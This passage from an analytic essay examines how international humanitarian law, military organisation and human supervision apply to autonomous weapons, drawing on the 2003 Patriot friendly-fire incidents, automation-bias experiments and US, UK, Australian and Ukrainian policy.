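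The duty to cancel an attack lasts until the attack ends, which for a searching munition is when it strikes, deactivates or runs out of fuel. The duty of constant care applies throughout military operations, so it covers the period after launch regardless of the dispute over when an attack begins.

### Judgement before launch and judgement during the mission

Some governments hold that people can complete the legal judgement before launch. According to Bruun and colleagues, Germany has argued that the duty to take precautions does not always require human intervention, provided users have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably and in line with the law, the rules of engagement and their intentions. Germany added that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself. The case for completing the judgement before launch is convincing for air defence, where a commander has no time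 to learn anything that could change it.

The main opposing legal argument rests on the cancellation rule in Article 57, which requires an attack to stop once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The Protocol's planning duties apply to those who plan or decide on an attack, but the cancellation rule doesn't name anyone, so it also covers a handler who had no part in the planning. The ICRC concludes that instructions issued before an attack can never be sufficient precautions on their own. Some states go further and read Article 57 as requiring human involvement while the weapon applies force.

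The words "becomes apparent" are a weak point in this argument. If a munition has no data link and nobody is watching the area, nothing will become apparent to anyone, and a force could seem to satisfy the rule by arranging not to know. The ICRC answers that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the brigade also has munitions that a crew guides by video, and these could stop the tanks just as well, Article 57 may require the commander to use them. The commander then has to justify, before launch, using a munition whose attack cannot be cancelled.

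Both views require a thorough assessment before activation, and the ICRC does not claim that existing law forbids every weapon that its operators cannot recall. They differ over how long the first assessment remains valid, which depends on how quickly the facts behind it can change. An assessment of an empty stretch of sea may remain valid all day. In the brigade's mission, a village might start to evacuate by road 40 minutes after launch. If the commander hears of it, the attack has to stop, or at least pause. The commander should therefore ask before launch whether such news would arrive and whether the crew could act on it. Whether a handler would notice the danger in time is a separate problem.

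### From a commander's intent to mission parameters

Under US Army doctrine, which Corn quotes, commanders should give subordinates an operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state, then leave them room for initiative. A lieutenant ordered to keep tanks from a bridge will realise that the task has lapsed if the bridge collapses, but a munition will keep searching. The staff therefore have to turn the commander's intent into mission parameters, because anything they leave out will have no effect on the munition. The parameters might be two models of tank, an area of four kilometres by five, a limit of two hours, a maximum of six engagements, and an instruction on what to do if the data link fails.

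According to the United Nations transcript of the CCW expert group's September 2026 talks, the American delegation proposed measures to deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served the military purpose for which someone had activated it. Such a measure needs a person who knows the purpose and can still reach the weapon, or a substitute such as a timer. Norway favoured limiting the number of engagements before someone has to authorise more. After three strikes, for example, the crew would have to look at the results before allowing a fourth.

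States disagreed about how far a weapon may change its own limits after launch. The expert group's draft of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), provided that the system must not be able to modify its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because a lawful update might stay within constraints that people had set earlier. China feared that the restriction would rule out reliable authorisation in advance. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the final text and said it understood that the weapon could still perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

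Turkey's reading is reasonable within its scope, because a munition has to choose its own flight path and nobody needs to approve every turn. Israel's test is harder to apply, because a person or the software has to determine whether a proposed change would violate IHL. If the software does this, people no longer make the judgement that the limits were meant to keep with them.

A commander can authorise changes in advance, but the planner must then assess the widest version of the mission. If the munitions may move their search box up to five kilometres along the road to follow the tanks, they can reach 40 square kilometres instead of 20, and the planner needs to know about civilian traffic throughout that area. If the commander instead decides during the mission to move the box, that decision requires an assessment of the new ground. A handler should not make that decision alone unless the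 order allows it.

Communications may fail because of terrain, a broken antenna or enemy jamming. The munition can then deactivate, return, or continue on its last instructions. China mentioned that some small systems deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, and Finland observed that onboard systems can still abort an attack when a human cannot. If users cannot supervise an autonomous weapon and switch it off, the ICRC wants the weapon to have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with self-deactivation as a backup.

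Deactivating when the link fails is the safest choice for civilians, but it would let the enemy defeat the munitions with a jammer, so a commander may want them to continue. If they do, a planner who expects jamming cannot count the ability to cancel as a legal precaution, and has to assess the full two hours as though nobody will be able to intervene. A compromise would be to let the munitions continue for only ten minutes, or only over ground that scouts have just found free of civilians. Someone has to choose among these options before launch, because nobody can send the munitions new instructions once the link has failed.

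### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes a formal way to make such decisions in advance, called an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. The people with authority over a weapon would record what they authorise it to do when events move too fast for them to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive.

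The decision-makers first spend a long period working with the system during development, training, exercises and trials, until they know how it behaves. Simulations slow down a missile defence so that people can examine each step, and speed up an underwater patrol that lasts months. For a swarm, they would break the group's behaviour down into parts that people can understand. With expert advice and no time pressure, the decision-makers then write a directive setting out which actions they accept and who is accountable for them. After an incident, lawyers could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed.

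A directive for the brigade might permit strikes on tanks in open country by day, exclude a zone around each village, and end the mission if the bridge falls. Its main benefit would be that officers had debated these points weeks before the mission, away from the fighting. It would also record what they had considered.

The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a patient decides about their own body, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk. A doctor at the bedside can still ask whether the directive fits the situation, but nobody in that position accompanies the munition. Devitt also describes the directive as a contract that places obligations on both the AI and its developer, but only the developer can have obligations. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough, and accepts that a contract may not fully explain emergent behaviour.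 Even with a good directive, a commander has to judge on the day whether it covers the circumstances the unit faces.

### The brigade's mission in numbers

Suppose that the munitions will meet 30 civilian vehicles during the two hours, and that they mistake each one for an armoured vehicle, and strike it, with probability 0.5%. These numbers are invented too. The chance that the munitions leave all 30 alone is 0.995 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 86%. The chance of at least one wrongful engagement, meaning a strike on a civilian vehicle by mistake, is therefore:

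1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 14%

If the planner halves both the search area and the duration, and traffic is even across the district and the afternoon, the munitions will meet a quarter as many civilian vehicles, or about 7.5. The chance falls to 1 − 0.995^7.5, or about 4%.

Different people control different parts of this calculation. The designers largely determined the error rate, and the reviewer accepted it for certain conditions. The planner chose the area and the duration and estimated the traffic. The tactical commander can accept the 14%, ask for a smaller mission, or use another weapon. The handler must enter the figures correctly, because a box in the wrong place would invalidate the calculation.

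The formula is valid only if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vehicle doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. Real errors often share a cause, such as low sun or a popular model of tractor. In an extreme case, the munitions might make no mistakes on 199 days out of 200 and misidentify every civilian vehicle on the remaining day. The average error rate would still be 0.5% per vehicle. The chance of any wrongful engagement would fall from 14% to 0.5%, but on the bad day the munitions would keep striking civilians until no munitions were left. A limit on the number of engagements protects against such failures much better than a low average error rate does. The formula also counts each vehicle once, although a circling munition may scan the same car many times and could misidentify it on any pass.

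Neither 14% nor 4% settles whether the attack is lawful. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes, but it does not say how probable such a strike must be. A lawyer could argue that a 14% chance is enough, and a strict one might say the same of 4%, since the planner knows that civilian vehicles sometimes match the profile. Others would answer that IHL requires only a reasonable, good-faith judgement based on the available information, not certainty.

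The duty to take precautions may matter more than the percentage. If the smaller mission would stop the tanks equally well, choosing the larger one would be hard to defend because it exposes civilians to more danger. Even the smaller mission may be unlawful if guided munitions could stop the tanks with less risk to civilians. The calculation also leaves out civilians near a tank that the munition identifies correctly, whom the commander must include when assessing proportionality.

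The calculation may affect how lawyers assess the mission afterwards. Bruun and colleagues found apparent agreement that an unintended incident does not violate IHL if it resulted from an error that nobody intended or foresaw, and if the force had taken sufficient care. A staff that had written "14%" in the plan could hardly call a strike on a farmer's car unforeseen, so it would have to rely on the care it had taken. Criminal liability would raise further questions. Staffs should still estimate the risk, because failing to estimate an obvious one would suggest a lack of care.

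### How much of the commander's role moves to developers

Field commanders cannot train a truly autonomous weapon the way they train soldiers, so Corn would shift much of the commander's role in ensuring legal compliance to the people who develop and approve the weapon. Corn wants national standards that require more confidence in such a weapon than an army has in a newly trained soldier. One reason is that experts can inspect and debug software, whereas a soldier's flaws may stay hidden until a massacre. Another is that the field commander will have no later chance to correct the weapon. Corn would also shift criminal responsibility towards procurement officials, but concedes that the current doctrine of command responsibility does not support this.

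The brigade's mission is evidence against the claim that field commanders have little influence. The planner cut the risk from 14% to 4% by halving both the area and the time. To do the same by engineering alone, the developers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.125%, a quarter of its former value. Corn's own discussion also relies on decisions in the field. Corn accepts that a weapon needs less ability to weigh proportionality if the force uses it only where there are few civilians, but someone near the front has to find out where the civilians are that day.

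But every calculation in the brigade depends on an error rate that nobody there measured. Suppose that the trials involved only cars and vans, that ten of the 30 civilian vehicles are tractors, and that the munitions mistake 5% of tractors for tanks. The tractors alone would then create about a 40% chance of a wrongful engagement. The planner would still calculate 14%, and the brigade could not discover the mistake before the first strike, however careful it was. Corn is right about this, and the argument grows stronger as weapons take over more of the planning. If a future system chose its own search area and tactics, the planner would have few limits to set, and compliance would depend mostly on the people who built and approved the system.

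Corn's confidence in debugging is less convincing. Engineers can correct a faulty line of code, but software that has learned from examples may contain no such line, and trials reveal only the failures that occur in the conditions tested. A better reason to hold the weapon to a higher standard than the soldier is that a flawed target profile affects every munition that uses it, while a soldier with poor judgement is only one member of a platoon. A reviewer should therefore give the planner separate error rates for tractors, trucks and buses, the conditions in which testers measured them, and a list of what they did not test, not just a certificate and one average error rate.

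## How well handlers can supervise the weapon

A commander who intends to cancel an attack if the facts change depends on a handler to notice the change, understand it and stop the weapon in time. According to the ICRC, nearly every autonomous weapon now in service has a person watching it. What that person can do depends on the weapon. A tank crew under rocket fire can do little more than decide when to switch on its active protection system, while the handler of a munition that circles farmland for two hours could in principle judge every strike. The best evidence on how well people supervise these weapons comes from two friendly-fire incidents in 2003 and from experiments with simpler tasks.

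### What a handler needs

Suppose one of the brigade's munitions has picked out a vehicle on a farm track, and the handler can still abort the strike for another 30 seconds. A screen that shows only the word "tank" gives the handler nothing to check. A useful display would show the sensor image, the features that matched the target profile, and the seconds left to abort. The handler also has to know the munition's typical mistakes beforehand, for example that a combine harvester seen from behind at dusk tends to match the profile. Otherwise, the handler may look at the image and wrongly take it as confirmation of the label.

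The same 30 seconds limit how many munitions one person can watch. Suppose each munition picks out a vehicle every ten minutes on average, at random moments, and the handler needs the full 30 seconds to assess one. With five munitions in the air, there is an 18% chance that another munition will pick out a vehicle while the handler is still assessing the first. With ten munitions the chance is 36%, and with twenty it is 61%. These invented figures are probably optimistic, because several munitions could pick out vehicles at once if a column entered the area. A force could obey a rule that a human must supervise every weapon and still leave many strikes unchecked.

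A handler who sees a mistake also needs permission to act on it. If every abort requires a major's approval and the major takes a minute to answer, a 30-second window for aborting is useless. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call this a responsibility-authority double bind, in which an organisation gives operators a task but withholds the authority they need to perform it. The simplest solution is to let any handler suspend an attack and to require a commander's approval to resume it. This suits a munition that hunts tanks, since the brigade can usually attack a missed tank later, but it suits missile defence less well, because holding fire against a real missile may kill the people the battery protects.

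Under customary international law, handlers, like all combatants, must also refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality would be obvious to any reasonable soldier. An order to delete the exclusion zone around a village and strike every car leaving it would qualify. But most unlawful uses of an autonomous weapon would not be obvious to the handler. An order to search a certain area for tanks until six o'clock seems ordinary, even if the target profile also matches tractors and the staff has ignored the harvest traffic. A handler who doesn't know those facts has no reason to refuse, though one who knows them and realises that they make the attack unlawful cannot rely on the order as a defence to a war crime. The duty is therefore a weak safeguard unless handlers may also question orders that look lawful, and know enough about the weapon to ask whether the staff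 has accounted for civilian vehicles it might mistake for targets.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent when a symbol on the battery's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

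Patriot's crew chose to launch at the Tornado, whereas an autonomous weapon would have engaged it without human intervention. The incident is still relevant because the crew's decision added very little to the computer's classification.

The inquiry found several contributing factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their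 training had concentrated on generic threats and included little on Iraqi missiles or false alarms. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Yet the crew had followed the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command agreed and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense".

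Less than two weeks later, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the campaign. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and two (18%) brought down friendly aircraft.

Enemy missiles were so rare that Patriot's two errors made up nearly a fifth of its engagements, and a crew needs this figure when deciding whether to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put the number of coalition flights at about 41,000, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Two errors in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, although not every flight passed within a Patriot's range. A crew that knew only the error rate per flight would naturally trust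 a missile warning.

The Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

Hawley traced the problem back further. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but this information never reached operator training or procedures. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged the Army to trust it. The Army's own inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills", and units tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had in a sense done what the Army trained them to do.

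### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a case like this, it is hard to distinguish from obedience to training. Experiments can at least control what people know and whether the machine is right.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

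Participants with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Because the advice was often right, these rates measure the AI's influence, not how often participants made mistakes. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice.

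In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). This information made almost no difference to the comparison group.

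These results are encouraging, but they do not show that military training made the cadets more careful, because West Point selects its students and the public had taken part three years earlier. Background in AI did not predict who would follow bad advice once the researchers adjusted for other factors, which weakens the case for solving the problem by teaching soldiers about AI. The cadets also rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44% of trials versus 45%). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of those refusals may reflect confidence in a first answer more than distrust of the algorithm.

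The larger limitation for autonomous weapons is that the experiment could detect only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. A handler may be more likely to make an error of omission by failing to step in when nothing on the screen suggests trouble. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a handler usually sees the machine's classification first, and the weapon strikes if the handler does nothing.

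*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real supervision. Its 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The AI always left the right action available in the first nine emergencies, but in the last one every action led to a crash.

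People with only one available action made better and faster decisions than those with more, but felt less responsible for the crash. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two had no detectable effect on accuracy or felt responsibility. Participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone. A handler with only an abort button may have a more meaningful choice, since aborting a strike usually keeps civilians safe. Each participant watched a single drone, so the results don't show how many weapons one person can supervise.

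Patriot crews trusted the system too much, whereas participants in the aircraft experiments rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Military crews can also reject correct information. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though, by their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Participants in the experiments may have trusted the advice less than the Patriot crew did because they could compare it with a picture of the aircraft. The Patriot crew had little more than a symbol on a radar screen to check it against.

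### Measuring the handler's contribution

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to measure how much a human operator contributes to what a machine does. The measure depends on how well an observer who knows everything the machine has sensed and recommended could predict the outcome. If the observer could always predict it, the operator has contributed nothing. The operator's share grows as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

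The measure uses entropy, which is information theory's standard measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two outcomes, one of which has probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain. The human share is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's information, divided by the total uncertainty:

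human share = H(outcome | machine) / H(outcome)

Suppose that half of all decisions are to engage, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The handler departs from the machine's advice 5% of the time, whichever way the advice points. The remaining uncertainty is:

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The handler's share is therefore 0.29 divided by 1, or about 0.29. If the handler departed from the advice only 1% of the time, the share would be 0.08. A handler who never departed from it would have a share of zero, even if official policy described them as in control.

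Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a hypothetical weapon whose operator and software each observe different signs of whether an object is a target. They assumed that the operator combines the two sources as well as possible. When the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%. The share was the same whether the weapon waited for approval or fired unless the operator objected, because the model ignores time. In practice, the difference between these two designs can be decisive, because if the operator is distracted for a minute, the first weapon holds fire and the second strikes.

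Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A classification system also gave its verdict as a red or green signal. They gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. For half the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped heavily, which made their own judgement unreliable. Every student worked with two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. Afterwards, they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

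| Student's own judgement | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' sense of responsibility followed their measured share fairly closely. The model's predictions were also close in most cases, but the less accurate students contributed almost four times as much as predicted when they had the accurate system. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by following the signal. Students judging rectangles are under much less pressure than a missile crew, so the percentages themselves would not carry over to a battery.

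Departing from the machine's advice in a large share of cases doesn't prove that a handler supervises it well. A handler who departed from the advice at random 5% of the time would have the same share as one whose departures, also 5%, all corrected real mistakes. A handler who carefully checked every target and always agreed with the machine would have a share of zero.

The result also depends on which decisions one counts. Suppose the machine proposes to strike half the vehicles it detects, and the handler aborts 5% of those strikes and never adds any. Across all vehicles, the handler's share is about 0.14. Across only the vehicles the machine proposed to strike, the share is 1, because the machine's proposal is always the same and only the handler's decisions change the outcome. A government that cited such a figure as proof of human control would have to state which decisions it covered.

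The measure does not capture legal duty either. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility, which they try to measure, from role responsibility, meaning the duties that an organisation assigns to someone. A handler with orders to watch for civilians has that duty even if the handler's share is 0.02. A share of 0.29 is an average over many decisions, so it does not mean that the handler bears 29% of the blame for a particular strike. The calculation also attributes to the machine the influence of the people who designed it or chose its search area. A very low share is more useful as a warning that the force is relying on someone who changes almost nothing but may still be blamed.

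### What improves supervision

The Patriot inquiry directly supports tighter mission parameters. It concluded that the software's criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. With them, the system might never have identified the Tornado as a missile, and nobody would have had to spot the error within a minute. Narrow criteria could miss an unexpected weapon, so someone has to decide whether that would be worse than misidentifying an aircraft. But this remedy depends less than any other on a handler's attention.

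Slowing the engagement would probably also have saved the Tornado. The experimental evidence for slowing down is weaker, because the harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's study gave participants both less time and a worse view of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Delay can also be dangerous. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting might have killed them. The brigade could more easily delay by having its munitions circle again before striking a tank.

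But armed forces are generally trying to go faster. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of twenty people, using the targeting software Maven, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the same software reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Maven informs decisions and does not strike targets itself, but a smaller staff means fewer people who might notice an error.

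Nearly 60 states have endorsed a political declaration under which they should train personnel to reduce automation bias. As the Patriot case showed, training can also create that bias. Exercises in which the software is always right are likely to teach misplaced trust. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Defense Science Board's full report, which Hawley quotes, called for scenarios that were confusing and included "unbriefed surprises". Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short general course on AI might make handlers more willing to follow the machine, although the curve compares different people and so cannot establish how a course would change any one of them. The time seems better spent teaching handlers the conditions in which their own weapon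 fails.

The evidence for certification is indirect, because none of these experiments compared certified handlers with uncertified ones. According to Hawley, Patriot evaluations focused on routine drills, which left crews and commanders believing they were ready for combat. The Army's inquiry later concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training. A certificate would mean more if handlers had to recognise false alarms and abort attacks to earn it, and had to requalify when the software changed.

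The evidence on interface design is stronger, though it comes mostly from outside the military. Kahn and colleagues summarise research showing that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently, while simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. If there is time, handlers could also enter their own classification before the display shows the machine's, as in the aircraft experiments. But handlers can verify a classification only if they have other information. The RAF inquiry judged that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise the Tornado.

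## How armed forces organise the people who operate autonomous weapons

Treaties oblige armed forces to have a responsible command, but each state decides which officer may release an autonomous weapon, who trains the handlers and who may stop a mission. Few states have published detailed rules.

Some military lawyers think ordinary command structures need little change. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compare an autonomous system with a platoon of Marines. The platoon chooses how to carry out its mission within its commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the law, and the system likewise has some freedom to act within limits that people have set. Both taught law at the US Naval War College, and Cherry had served on the American delegation to the CCW expert group. Their comparison holds for orders, but a weapon cannot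 question an order or face a court martial for ignoring one, so it matters who the people around it are and whom they answer to.

### The United States

The most detailed public rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treated it as current policy in July 2026, and there has been no public sign of a successor since.

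The directive separates approval of a weapon from approval of an attack. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development. The same officials must approve the weapon again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets or intended environment differ substantially.

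Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and similar objects. The Phalanx would therefore be exempt, but a munition that searches for tanks over farmland would need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not specify what rank is needed to order an attack. It leaves the decision to rules of engagement and to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or in a field such as space. These commanders must use each weapon only in ways that match how it was designed, tested and approved. If officials approved a munition for use against warships at sea, a combatant commander could not simply use it against trucks.

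The US military services, such as the Army and the Navy, train and certify operators, so the organisation that certifies a crew is usually not the one that sends it into action. This separation gives some protection against a commander who wants crews in the field before they are ready, but a combatant commander who finds a crew badly prepared has to get the service to fix the training.

The directive requires the controls to give trained operators clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or request further input from an operator. But the directive does not require someone to watch every autonomous weapon, because supervision is a condition only of certain exemptions. It also does not settle whether a handler may halt an attack without a superior's permission.

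A Senate committee tried to fill some of these gaps in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, its draft defence bill would require systems that operators can supervise, with adequate monitoring data and ways to intervene and take manual control. It would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to check the weapons under realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers, but only the directive applies until a bill becomes law.

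Outsiders can hardly check how well the directive works. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that congressional researchers in 2019 knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review, and that a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons in January 2023. Every system so far may have been exempt, or the reviews may be secret. The evidence on the Pentagon's broader AI guidelines is clearer. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding, based on officials' own statements, that weapons and other projects with AI did not always follow those guidelines closely. This does not establish a breach of Directive 3000.09, but it is a reason not to assume that the Pentagon follows its policies in practice.

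### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that each military department will introduce specialist career paths for people who work with autonomous systems. Vincent later obtained a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without it.

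The career paths could matter most to handlers, because a specialist who stays with one kind of weapon for years has time to learn how it fails, which many of the Patriot soldiers of 2003 did not have.

It is less clear whether the new commander will direct attacks or mainly supply crews and equipment to others. The memo's mission statement is largely about building and sustaining unmanned forces with industry. The Senate committee's version of such a command would have covered training, doctrine and operational employment. A headquarters responsible for all three could correct bad training quickly, but its commanders would also be judging the readiness of crews they were impatient to use.

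Hegseth also wants operators and companies to adapt equipment together in fast cycles, with more decisions made near the front. This is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, under which a substantially different weapon would need senior approval twice. An engineer who adjusts a munition's target recognition after each week's fighting may soon have produced such a weapon. The Pentagon could speed up the reviews, grant waivers, or approve a wide range of changes in advance. With waivers or advance approval, the officer in the field would be relying on a review of something other than the weapon's current software.

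### The United Kingdom and Australia

British policy places more emphasis on the chain of command. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". According to *UK Intervention*, the United Kingdom's 2023 statement to the CCW expert group, the people accountable once a weapon is in use are the trained operators, the commanders at every level with operational or tactical responsibility, and the specialists who advise them. They carry out that responsibility through the chain of command, under orders, directives and standing procedures.

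Including advisers is unusual and useful, because a commander may depend heavily on the engineer who explains what a sensor can distinguish. But the statement does not specify which rank may authorise an attack or who may stop one. Those details belong in rules of engagement and operational orders, which governments seldom publish. A list that runs from the operator through every level of command is also open to Article 36's objection to guiding principle (d), that when so many people share responsibility, nobody may be held responsible.

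Australia described a "system of control" to the expert group in 2019. It runs from design and legal review, through the training and certification of operators, to targeting orders and an evaluation after the action. Authority to attack comes from the ordinary targeting process, and the ability to intervene depends on the weapon and the mission. The Australian approach realistically treats control as the sum of many people's work, but it protects civilians only if the people at each stage pass on what they have learned. This did not happen with Patriot's test results.

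### Ukraine

In 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces, but many drone crews still serve in ordinary brigades and take their orders from them. A crew typically has a pilot, someone to navigate or watch a second video feed, and someone to prepare the explosives. The video often goes to a command post as well, so an officer several kilometres away can follow the flight and tell the crew to attack or break off. Military schools, civilian schools and volunteer organisations all train pilots, which makes a uniform standard hard to maintain.

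A pilot steers most of these drones to a target, so they are not autonomous weapons. Some have software that takes over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the link, and follows the object the pilot has marked. Under the American definition, these are still semi-autonomous weapons because a person chose the target. But once the link is lost, neither the pilot nor the officer can call off the attack, even if a civilian steps out beside the target.

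Ukraine also uses rewards to influence which targets its crews attack. Units submit video of their strikes and, once officials confirm the hits, receive points that they can exchange for new equipment. By changing how many points a tank or artillery piece is worth, the government can redirect hundreds of crews without giving them orders. The scheme does not change which targets are lawful, but it rewards hits, so a crew earns nothing for rightly abandoning an attack.

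It is unclear how far Ukrainian forces have used fully autonomous weapons. In 2023 the maker of the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out some attacks without an operator. The company had a commercial interest in the claim, and no public record shows who authorised those flights, what limits they set or what the drones hit. Ukraine also appears to have no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09 to compare the practice against.

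### Why a warship needs an officer

Rain Liivoja and co-authors argued in 2022 that international law requires military units and some military platforms, most clearly warships, to be under command. For units, the requirement follows from responsible command. As Devitt reports their view, legal responsibility for an autonomous system requires a human who directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. That person does not have to control the system continuously. A sleeping captain still commands the ship, because the officer on watch follows the captain's orders and can wake the captain.

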